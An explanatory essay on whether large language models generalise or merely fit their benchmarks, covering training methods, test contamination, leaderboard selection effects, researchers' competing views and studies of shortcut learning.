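# Do large language models generalise, or are they fitted to their benchmarks?

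## Training, testing and the meaning of generalisation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, until its output fits a vast body of examples. In machine learning, generalisation means success on cases that were not in the training data. Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but they disagree about what high scores show. On the test-fitting account, high scores mostly result from training aimed at the measured tasks, which competition between developers encourages, and are weak evidence of how a model will do on other tasks. The general-ability account attributes them mostly to ability that carries over to tasks outside the training. Both sides use the words "generalise" and "overfit", each of which has several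 meanings.

### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect and clean text from across the internet and run the model over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The exercise throughout is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), training maximises the sum, over every position t in the text, of

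log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 contributes zero and a tiny probability contributes a large negative number, so the procedure keeps shifting the weights towards values that make the real text more probable. If a page contains the words "half of 48 is 24", the weights move slightly so that "24" becomes more likely after "half of 48 is". The product is a base model, which has a broad stock of information and continues whatever text it receives.

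Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes each example for reasoning tasks as a question, a written line of reasoning and an answer. Training raises the probability that the model will produce that reasoning and answer when given the question, so the model learns to imitate reasoning from another source.

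In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards (most papers write "verifiable rewards"), the developer supplies questions and correct answers but no written reasoning. The model writes its own attempt, and a program checks the result. In mathematics the program may compare the model's answer with a known one, and in coding it may run the model's code against tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) explains. A set of tasks with such a check is called a training environment. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences replace the automatic check.

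If a model attempts one arithmetic question eight times and gets the right number three times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, a common algorithm for this stage, in its simplest form subtracts that average from each attempt's reward. The correct attempts then score +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375, and training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes a similar setup in nanochat, a small open-source project for building chat models, where a program extracts the final number from each solution and compares it with the answer key. The program checks only that number, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a solution with sound steps.

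Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning let developers choose quite precisely which kinds of task a model is trained on. Tasks that can be checked automatically suit reinforcement learning and are also the easiest to turn into tests, so a training environment and a benchmark can look almost identical.

### Benchmarks and the separation of test items

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes how a benchmark works. A system produces outputs for a set of inputs whose right answers are known, and the evaluator scores the outputs. He considers benchmarks a major driver of progress in AI because every team faces the same test and the test is easy to repeat.

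GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic that Cobbe and colleagues published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), is a typical example. It contains about 8,500 short word problems that take two to eight steps each, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contract workers wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the set only if the two answers agreed. Cobbe and colleagues set aside 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the general practice as splitting the data, letting model builders do what they like with the training part, and ranking the models on the test part.

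Training and test data are kept separate because memorisation can look like understanding. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. One learns every past question by heart, while the other has a poor memory but is good enough at spotting patterns to answer 90% of questions correctly. The first student scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer any new ones, on which the second may still score 90%.

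A test score can be inflated even when the test items are kept out of the training data. If a developer builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that version's lead is probably luck on those particular items. The usual precaution is to choose between versions using a third portion of the data, the validation set, before touching the test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* acknowledges that this is harder in practice, because few teams can get a new test set for every round of experiments. A stricter arrangement is to withhold the test items from developers altogether. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a testing programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), developers submit their models and the institute runs them on sequestered data.

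Large language models make it harder to keep test data separate from training data. Earlier systems learned from a benchmark's own training portion. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) observed in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that the prevailing practice by 2024 was to test models without deliberately training them on that portion. But pretraining text comes from across the internet, where benchmark questions also circulate. Test items, or near-copies that ask the same thing in other words, can therefore enter the training data unintentionally, which is a form of contamination. Outsiders often cannot check for it, because many developers disclose little about their training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, therefore split their material by date, using text from before a model's training cutoff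 in place of the training set and treating later text as unseen.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap puts a number on the difference between remembered and new questions:

generalisation gap = accuracy on training items − accuracy on unseen items

A hypothetical model that answers 7,125 of the 7,500 GSM8K training problems correctly (95%) and 800 of the 1,000 test problems (80%) has a generalisation gap of 15 percentage points. Textbooks usually calculate the gap from error rates, here 5% and 20%, and its size is the same.

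A small gap between training and test scores does not show that a model is good. A model that scores 40% on both sets of arithmetic problems has no gap but is bad at arithmetic. A small gap may also be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured score on 1,000 test items will usually fall within about 2.5 points of that figure, so a gap of one or two points may not reflect a real difference.

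Contamination makes the gap between training and test scores look smaller than it is. If 300 of the 1,000 test problems were also in the training data, the imaginary model would get 95% of those right (285) and 80% of the other 700 (560). Its test score would be 84.5%, and the measured gap would shrink from 15 points to 10.5, even though the model would be no better at problems that were not in its training data.

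The formula also does not specify where the unseen items come from. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain that a test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on a wider population of questions only if the test items come from that population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the fixed questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. Neither figure measures performance on questions of a different kind.

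### Two failures called overfitting

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it matches its training data more closely than it matches the pattern behind that data. In arguments about benchmarks, "overfitting" can mean either of two failures, which require different tests.

One way a model can be fitted to a benchmark is by memorising the test items. For example, it answers 72 because the question appeared with that answer in its training data. An evaluator can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind, on which the model's accuracy will drop.

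A model can also become good at one kind of test without becoming good at what its makers wanted to measure. In a collection of school problems, for example, the word "altogether" might almost always signal addition. A model that relies on this cue will answer new problems by the same writers correctly, so its generalisation gap may be close to zero, but it will fail when "altogether" appears in a problem that calls for subtraction. Hardt, summarising the critics' case, describes researchers who "overfit to benchmarks" in this way, with models that exploit artefacts (accidental regularities in a dataset) and scores that give a skewed picture of what the models can do.

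The second failure is an old problem in psychological testing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that mathematical skill is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the construct its makers intended. A perfect score does not prove that the test taker has the skill. Saxon and colleagues point out that a studious scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam.

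A score can mislead in this way without any cheating. Training on the test task is legitimate practice on the kind of question a benchmark contains, without its actual items. Chollet objects that with unlimited training data experimenters can "buy" any level of skill at a chosen task, and that this hides how well the system generalises. He thinks people read too much into the scores because they reason from the human case. A person who plays chess well must have used a general capacity to learn it, so the skill is good evidence of that capacity. The same inference fails for a program that acquired its skill another way. He grants that a task-specific score is a good measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. Someone who needs software only for school arithmetic can take a clean GSM8K score more or less at face value. The score can mislead when it is read as evidence about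 mathematics in general, or about reasoning.

### Four distances from the training data

It helps to ask how far a test item is from anything in the training data. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale of this distance for programming problems. Each step along the scale removes something that the test item shares with a training problem: first the programming language, then the story around the problem, then the underlying task, and finally the family of algorithms. For school arithmetic, a coarser scale with four distances is enough.

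In one GSM8K training problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. Half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72. This example uses a hypothetical model trained on no mathematics other than GSM8K's training problems.

The test closest to the training data repeats a training item word for word. If the model answers 72, it has stored the problem or can solve it, but the evaluator cannot tell which.

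A reworded item changes the story but keeps the numbers and the calculation. For example, a baker sells 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does the baker sell in total? The answer is still 72. A correct reply shows that the model does not depend on the exact wording, but it does not show that the model can calculate, because a stored link from "48" and "half" to "72" would be enough. If the baker sells 50 loaves on Monday instead, the answer is 75, which that link would not produce.

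That change of number already leads into the next distance, a new item of a kind the model was trained on. In a fuller example, Natalia sells 60 clips in April, a third as many in May, and 15 more in June than in May, at $2 a clip. How much money does she take? She sells 20 clips in May and 35 in June, which makes 115 over the three months, so she takes $230. The model has to combine several operations in an order it has not seen before, but the problem is still of a familiar kind, with a short story, a few elementary operations and one number at the end. GSM8K's 1,000 test problems are at this distance, provided that neither they nor near-copies have leaked into the training data.

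An item of an untrained kind requires a type of answer that the model was not trained to give. An example is to prove that if Natalia sells an even number of clips in April and half as many in May, her total is always divisible by three. A pupil can write April's number as 2n, which makes May's n and the total 3n. The arithmetic is easier than in the June problem, but the answer has to be an argument that covers every possible number of clips, and the model was trained only to produce a single figure.

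Three imaginary models show how much depends on the distance. The percentages are invented.

| Accuracy on | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same items | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Reworded items | 35% | 94% | 94% |
| New items of a trained kind | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Items of an untrained kind | 0% | 8% | 65% |

Model A has memorised its training problems and can do little else. Whether model B generalises depends on the items used to test it. Its gap is 7 points on new items of a trained kind, where most people would say it generalises, but 89 points on items of an untrained kind, where it plainly does not. Models B and C would tie on the benchmark, and an evaluator who has only new items of a trained kind cannot tell them apart, even if those items are fresh and carefully kept secret.

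Machine-learning researchers have terms for the boundary between the last two distances. Generalisation is in-distribution when the process that generated the test items is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training items, and out-of-distribution otherwise. In an example from *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a translation system trained on United Nations documents faces an in-distribution problem when it translates new United Nations documents. Translating private letters would be an out-of-distribution problem. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the difficulty of out-of-distribution generalisation depends on the structure and size of the shift, so the term covers a wide range of distances. Studies of generalisation also vary considerably in what they test. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in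 NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing research, classifies them along five axes, including the type of generalisation and the source of the shift in the data.

The boundary between one kind of question and another is partly a matter of judgement. A three-month sales problem is surely the same kind as a two-month one, but it is harder to classify a sales problem in Swahili, or one that uses a chart instead of a story. Classification is harder still for real language models than for the imaginary one, because their pretraining text almost certainly contains proofs about divisibility. A question can therefore differ in kind from the tasks that developers chose to train the model on and still resemble something in the pretraining text.

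## The argument that competition trains models to the test

On the test-fitting account, competition leads developers to train for every benchmark that attracts attention, and they end up with models that score highly everywhere but can do little beyond the measured tasks. Several researchers have argued for parts of this view, mostly in interviews and short essays. Put together, their points form the following argument:

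1. The press, the industry and other researchers judge developers by public scores.
2. Developers must choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and they choose them with those scores in view.
3. Each training environment that they add raises performance on its own task.
4. Nothing in the training procedure favours solutions that carry over to other tasks.
5. Therefore, with enough environments, a developer can get high scores on every benchmark even if the model has no general ability.

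If the argument is right, current models may still have general ability, but their high scores do not prove it, because they could score the same without it.

### Public scores as targets

One of the most closely watched public scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023. Visitors type in a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model i a skill value β_i and sets

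P(model i beats model j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

Two models of equal skill each win half the time. The formula also accounts for the strength of the opponents, so it can rank models that have never been compared directly.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the rating they preferred. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They also noted that a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model on 21 November. They think a company is unlikely to reach the top twice in a week unless it is testing several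 versions at once.

Luck inflates the best of several ratings just as it inflates the best of several test scores. If β̂ is a rating measured from a limited number of votes, the highest of N such ratings is, on average, above a typical one:

E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k], for N of 2 or more

Suppose luck typically moves a rating by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The higher of two identical versions' ratings would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high.

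Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points, so chance may explain all of the first difference and much of the second. Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results, because they work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests.

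Private testing of this kind selects among finished models and does not train them. It is still good evidence that large companies care about a public ranking, since they worked hard to do well on it.

But developers also have private tests. A company that sells a model to law firms or programmers has reason to test whether the model can do their work, and it can build internal evaluations to find out. Singh and colleagues report that a developer typically finishes with several candidate versions, each better at different things, and chooses among them by weighing many evaluations. Both versions of Aya-Vision-32B had done well on internal measures before they went to Chatbot Arena.

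Private evaluations weaken the first premise but do not refute it. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on a public leaderboard can settle the choice between close candidates. An internal test can also become a target. If researchers build a new training environment whenever the model fails such a test, the internal score will rise for the same reason as a public score, and outsiders cannot check whether this has happened.

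### How developers choose training tasks

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*) that reinforcement learning requires choices that pretraining does not. Developers pretrain on all the text they can get, so they do not have to think hard about which text to include. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide what each training environment should teach, and they could build a huge variety of them. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing new environments, and he suggested that these teams take inspiration from benchmarks, perhaps without meaning to, because they want good scores on release.

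He was trying to explain why models did very well on difficult tests, yet might respond to a bug report by introducing a second bug and then, when the user complained about that one, bring back the first. He offered two explanations, the influence of benchmarks on training and the possibility that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar claim with more confidence in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). He argues that developers can use a benchmark's automatic check to supply training rewards, and can generate artificial examples that resemble its questions. He thinks teams inevitably build training environments close to the benchmarks, and he lost trust in benchmarks during 2025 as a result. He describes the models' abilities as "jagged", with peaks around tasks that a program can check.

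The evidence for this premise is testimony from Sutskever, who was repeating what he had heard, and Karpathy, who does not name a model or an environment. Both men know the industry well, but neither provides a record that would settle the matter, such as a list of a company's training environments with the reason for building each one. Sutskever also has an interest in the question, because his company is betting on a different approach. He told Patel that staying out of the market protects the company from a commercial "rat race".

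Andrew Ng's *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* supports the claim that developers choose their training tasks piece by piece. Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes researchers who find or generate large amounts of data for one programming language or one niche in finance, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it can practise. Customers want these skills, however, so Ng's account leaves open how often developers choose tasks with a benchmark in mind.

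Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a different account of the purpose of these environments in a 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. Patel asked why companies were building environments to teach models particular software, such as the messaging program Slack, if models were becoming able to learn on the job. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said its goal was to collect a wide range of training tasks so that the model would generalise, not to cover every skill. He compared this with pretraining, which does not cover every possible combination of words either.

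Amodei's answer is about what companies intend, which does not determine whether their models generalise. A company may build training environments for breadth and find that each improves only its own task, or it may train only for benchmarks and produce ability that carries over to other work.

### Gains on the trained task

Hardly anyone disputes that training on a task improves performance on that task. Amodei told Patel that other companies had reported log-linear gains on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern there and on a wide variety of other tasks. Log-linear means that

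score ≈ a + b × log(training time)

where a and b are constants. Each doubling of the training time then adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds 4 points, for example, a model needs five doublings, or 32 times as much training, to go from 60 to 80. Progress is expensive but predictable, at least until the score approaches its maximum. Karpathy likewise attributes most of the progress in 2025 to longer runs of reinforcement learning on models of roughly the same size as before.

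Singh and colleagues' experiment on Chatbot Arena data bears more directly on the test-fitting account because it also looked at other tasks. They fine-tuned models on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from the site. On ArenaHard, a set of test prompts drawn from the same source, the win rate rose from 23.5% with the 0% mixture to 49.9% with the 70% mixture. The benefit for other tasks was limited, as one would expect if the training mostly taught the models what Chatbot Arena's visitors ask and like. However, the total amount of training was fixed, so examples from the site replaced other examples, which may have held back the other scores. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning may have different effects.

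To illustrate what this sort of training does, Sutskever asked Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve short, difficult coding problems against the clock. One student practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competitive programming problem they can find and then generate more.

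The analogy makes a persuasive case that when two students get similar results and one needed a hundred times as much practice, talent is a better explanation for the other's success. But it does not show that the student who practised more has no talent, or that the practice taught nothing useful for other kinds of programming. Patel also asked what the student who practised less had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever replied that the student simply had the "it" factor, which does not explain where general ability comes from or whether a model could acquire it through training.

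### Whether training favours solutions that carry over

The claim that nothing in training favours solutions that generalise comes from Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He made it in a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. He argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, will produce a solution to the problems the model has seen, but that when some possible solutions generalise well and others badly, nothing in the algorithm will make it produce one that generalises well.

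A small mathematical example shows the difficulty. Suppose the training examples say that an input of 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 3. Two rules that fit them perfectly are

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

For the next input, f gives 4 and g gives 10. Both rules have a training error of zero, so the error gives no reason to switch from one to the other.

Sutton makes an exception for problems that have only one solution. If only one method gets all the training problems right, training will find it. He thinks this may explain some of the successes of language models in mathematics, but he does not call it generalisation, because there was no choice between a good solution and a bad one. Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "generalisation". A model that has found the only correct method will succeed on new problems that the method covers, which is generalisation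 in the usual machine-learning sense.

Patel objected that although a program can meet its specification in many ways, models were getting better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton answered that researchers cause this by adjusting a system until they find a version that generalises well. This may be right as a criticism of the algorithms, but it matters less to someone assessing whether a finished model generalises, regardless of whether the algorithm or the researchers are responsible. Sutton's answer also suggests that competition could help produce general ability. If developers test their models on unfamiliar tasks and keep the versions that do best, they will be selecting for solutions that carry over to new tasks.

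The claim about gradient descent is probably too strong as well. Common training algorithms have a built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others with the same training error, and in supervised learning they often favour solutions that work on new data. It is much less clear how far this helps a language model with a task unlike any it was trained on.

The main reply from the general-ability side is that broad training makes one shared solution cheaper than many separate ones. The two rules above illustrate the idea. If a fourth training example says that 4 gives 4, g no longer fits. A rival to f can still match all four examples, but it needs an extra factor:

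h(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

This rule gives 29 for an input of 5. Every further example makes the rival rule longer, while f stays the same length. A table that stored each answer separately would also grow with every example. Since a model has a fixed number of weights, sufficiently varied training should eventually leave room only for solutions that many tasks can share.

The reply leaves open how much variety is enough, and it works only if the tasks have something in common. Long division and long multiplication obviously do, but it is harder to say what a mathematics contest shares with booking a flight on a website.

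Amodei argues from the history of OpenAI's early models. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and that improvement on such text did not carry over well to other kinds. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-2, on a broad collection of web pages, and it began to generalise. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would by fitting a straight line, although it had never seen that exact exercise. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He also said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks a program can check to tasks it cannot, but he gave no figures.

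The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so the breadth of its training text may not explain all of the improvement. Breadth is also harder to achieve in reinforcement learning. Web pages cover a vast range of subjects without anyone planning it, but people have to design training environments, and a thousand environments modelled on benchmarks might cover only a small part of what users need. Sutskever drew a similar contrast, telling Patel that more pretraining made a model better at almost everything more or less uniformly, and that he did not think the same was true of reinforcement learning.

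### Competition between solutions inside a network

If solutions have to share limited space, they may compete inside a single model, separately from any rivalry between companies. A network can contain several circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a computation. One circuit might repeat a familiar pattern while another works out the answer. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied which kind of behaviour prevails at different points in pretraining.

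The researchers used two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers have published the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Both families were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule of thumb recommends for their size, so too little training cannot explain the results. The researchers gave each checkpoint six kinds of test in which a tempting shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

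| Test | What the model sees | Shortcut answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with praise labelled "negative" and criticism "positive", then the phrase "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose answer is always 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
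| Surprising truths | Obviously true or false claims, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 100 everyday facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about that person | None specified | The person's name, or further facts such as the name of their doctor |

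For every test except the last, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the shortcut and to the right answer. This avoids counting a model as wrong just because it formatted its reply badly.

During training, the models switched back and forth between relying on shortcuts and avoiding them, although most people would expect them to outgrow shortcuts gradually. On a version of the successive-answers test, the largest OLMo3 model, with 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. On one of the hidden-identity tests, it named the person about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The 7-billion-weight model often relied on the shortcut throughout.

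Wen and colleagues checked several more mundane explanations. Scores on ten ordinary datasets remained stable over the same period, so the models were not simply erratic. The swings also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so they can't be explained by a small change tipping answers from just right to just wrong. A single further training step had almost no effect, even when the step was large. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

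Their preferred explanation is that the shallow circuits form early and the more general ones then have to compete with them for capacity. The text in each stretch of training may determine which circuits prevail. Two of their results fit this explanation well. The larger model, which has more capacity, gave the right answer more often. And when the researchers continued training from one checkpoint, they could keep the model on either the shortcut or the right answer by selecting the text. With randomly selected text, it switched between the two. The second experiment was small and used only one of the tests. Both results come from the models' answers, so neither shows the circuits directly.

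A checkpoint that relied on the shortcut for one dataset often gave the right answers for another, so the model did not switch modes as a whole. Even between two collections of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. Correlations were higher in larger models, which suggests that their good and bad periods affect a wider range of tasks.

These swings affect what later training achieves. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The stronger checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the weaker one scored 29.8%. Guessing would give 25%. The stronger checkpoint came from earlier in training, after 4.5 trillion tokens rather than 4.9 trillion, and it also beat the final checkpoint. Further pretraining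 improved performance on the kinds of task the model was trained on without improving its reasoning elsewhere.

These results only partly support the test-fitting argument. They show that ordinary scores can stay level while a model's tendency to generalise rises and falls, so a developer who watches only those scores could miss the change. But they also show that general solutions form without anyone choosing environments to produce them, and more often in larger models. The models were small by commercial standards, and most of the tests were deliberately simple. Wen and colleagues say that their findings do not refute the claim that larger scale improves generalisation.

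The capacity argument also assumes that the simpler solution will generalise, which is true only if the real pattern is simple. Wen and colleagues claimed in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper to have falsified the belief that "simpler solutions generalize better" as a general rule. The Lifeboat Foundation (2026) reposted that abstract in May as *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. The claim does not appear in the September abstract, so it deserves less weight than their other results.

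### The missing premise about transfer

The argument moves easily from "developers train for every score" to "models generalise poorly", but the second statement does not follow from the first. It also requires the solutions learned in one environment to be of little use elsewhere. A simplified calculation shows why this matters:

score on a trained task = starting level + gain from its own environment + gain from other environments

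score on an untrained task = starting level + gain from other environments

Suppose a model scores 30% on two tasks, and training raises its score to 85% on the one that has its own training environment. If that environment produced the whole 55-point gain, the model will still score 30% on the untrained task. If it produced 15 points and other environments produced 40, and those others help the untrained task just as much, the model will score 70% there. The benchmark score for the trained task is 85% in both cases. Real gains do not add up so neatly, and training in other environments can even lower a score. Sutton reminded Patel that training a network on something new often damages what it had learned before.

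Experiments can measure how much learning one task helps with another by training models on some tasks and testing them on others. Sutskever seems to recognise that this is an empirical question. He told Patel that benchmark-inspired training could explain a great deal if one also assumes that models generalise inadequately. He considers that assumption obviously true, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

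A model might need a thousand times as many examples as a person and still learn something that it can apply widely, so the comparison with people is not decisive. Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do, and told Patel that this is a puzzle, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens and nobody encounters trillions of words. He thinks it probably does not matter, and compares pretraining to something between human learning and human evolution, which also took a very long time.

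High scores could also have several causes at once. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year on an online forum, lists real gains in general capability, hidden contamination and training aimed at benchmarks, and says the proportions are unknown. The mix may well differ between models and tasks.

Ng takes a position between the two accounts. He considers language models far more general than earlier systems, which could predict house prices or play chess but not both. He also thinks they are far less general than people, who can adapt to a much wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice. He does not expect this to stall progress, because he thinks developers can keep adding data and environments piece by piece, and the models' limited generalisation will extend the benefit of each addition. If he is right, a developer could cover a large share of the work that people want done without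 building a model that learns as broadly as a person. The model would still be weak, mainly at tasks that nobody had thought to train it for.

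## What each account predicts

Both accounts can explain high benchmark scores, so evidence favours one over the other only where their predictions differ. Such evidence is most convincing when someone wrote the predictions down before seeing the result. The table gives each account's predictions for six observations.

| Observation | Test-fitting account | General-ability account |
|---|---|---|
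| Fresh test of the same kind | A clear fall if the model memorised test items, little or none if it only practised that kind of question | Little or no fall |
| Reworded test | A fall, because the model relies on familiar wording or cues | Little or no fall |
| Equal preparation for all models | Leads shrink and rankings change | Most of the ranking survives |
| Untrained task | Low accuracy, whatever the model's benchmark scores | Higher accuracy for models with higher benchmark scores |
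| Unsolved problem | Success only where familiar steps are enough | Some success where they are not |
| Paid work | Success mainly on jobs that resemble trained tasks | Success across most kinds of job, rising with benchmark scores |

The test-fitting account's prediction for a fresh test depends on which kind of overfitting it assumes. If a model's score stayed steady on the fresh test, that would count against memorisation, but hardly at all against the claim that the developer trained the model for the test. The accounts' predictions differ much more for tasks the model wasn't trained on.

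Equal preparation means that an evaluator gives every model the same training on a task before scoring it. If one model led only because its developer had already trained it on that task, the others should catch up.

Performance on paid work is harder to interpret. A capable model may fail because it can't see a client's files, and a narrowly trained one may succeed because its developer built training environments for that job.

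A fair prediction about unsolved problems has to specify in advance how much people may help, including who picks the problems and who checks the answers, and how much computing each problem gets. *Q* (2026), a note on the pace of discovery from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. It also suggests several reasons why AI might speed up discovery in one field and not another, including how much people spend on running the models and how much companies keep secret.

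### Cunningham's lookup-table theory

Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* gives the sharpest version of the test-fitting account. He proposes that a language model can do a task if its training data include similar enough tasks, and fails otherwise. On this view, models generalise less well than people but make up for it with far more training data. The theory does not depend on developers' motives, since the similar tasks could come from an environment modelled on a benchmark or from an ordinary web page.

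Cunningham, a researcher at METR, classifies tasks by difficulty and by rarity. A task is rare if people seldom face it, so few examples of it reach the training data. A standard problem from a graduate textbook is difficult but common, while sorting a list of towns by their third letter is easy but rare. The theory predicts that rarity, relative to difficulty, matters more for models than for people.

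His example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. The king might be able to move two squares at a time, for instance. A typical person may be somewhat better at chess than at chmess. Cunningham expects a typical language model to be far better at chess, because so much of its skill comes from imitation. The prediction compares two differences:

(model's chess score − model's chmess score) > (person's chess score − person's chmess score)

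Suppose people who win 60% of their chess games against a certain program win 50% at chmess. If the theory is right, a model that also wins 60% at chess should do much worse than 50% at chmess. A score of 52% would count against the theory. A lower score at chmess than at chess is not enough to support the theory, because people's scores fall too.

Models can still do a rare task if it breaks down into common ones. Cunningham gives the example of multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. Few people have asked for both together, but each is a common kind of request.

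His note is an unfinished draft, and it lists only observations that fit the theory. One is that models do worse on software tasks that take people longer. He cites a correlation of 85% from METR's work, though he has marked the passage for correction. He says this is because long tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to include a rare one. If 1 part in 20 is rare, a task with 2 parts has a 90% chance of containing no rare part (0.95²), and a task with 20 parts has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰).

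Random mistakes would produce the same pattern. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, relays an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that a model which gets 5% of steps wrong will usually fail a task that needs 15 correct steps. Its chance of success would be 46%. Repeated attempts could help separate the two explanations. A model that lacks a rare skill should keep failing at the same part of the task, whereas random mistakes should occur in different places and some attempts should succeed.

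Cunningham also notes that a model which beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. He suggests this is because the big developers all try to cover roughly the same tasks in their training data. But general ability would also make scores rise together, so this observation does little to distinguish between the accounts. *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* gives the example that models write better Python than OCaml, a programming language that is much rarer online. This also does little to distinguish between the accounts, because any learner does better with more examples.

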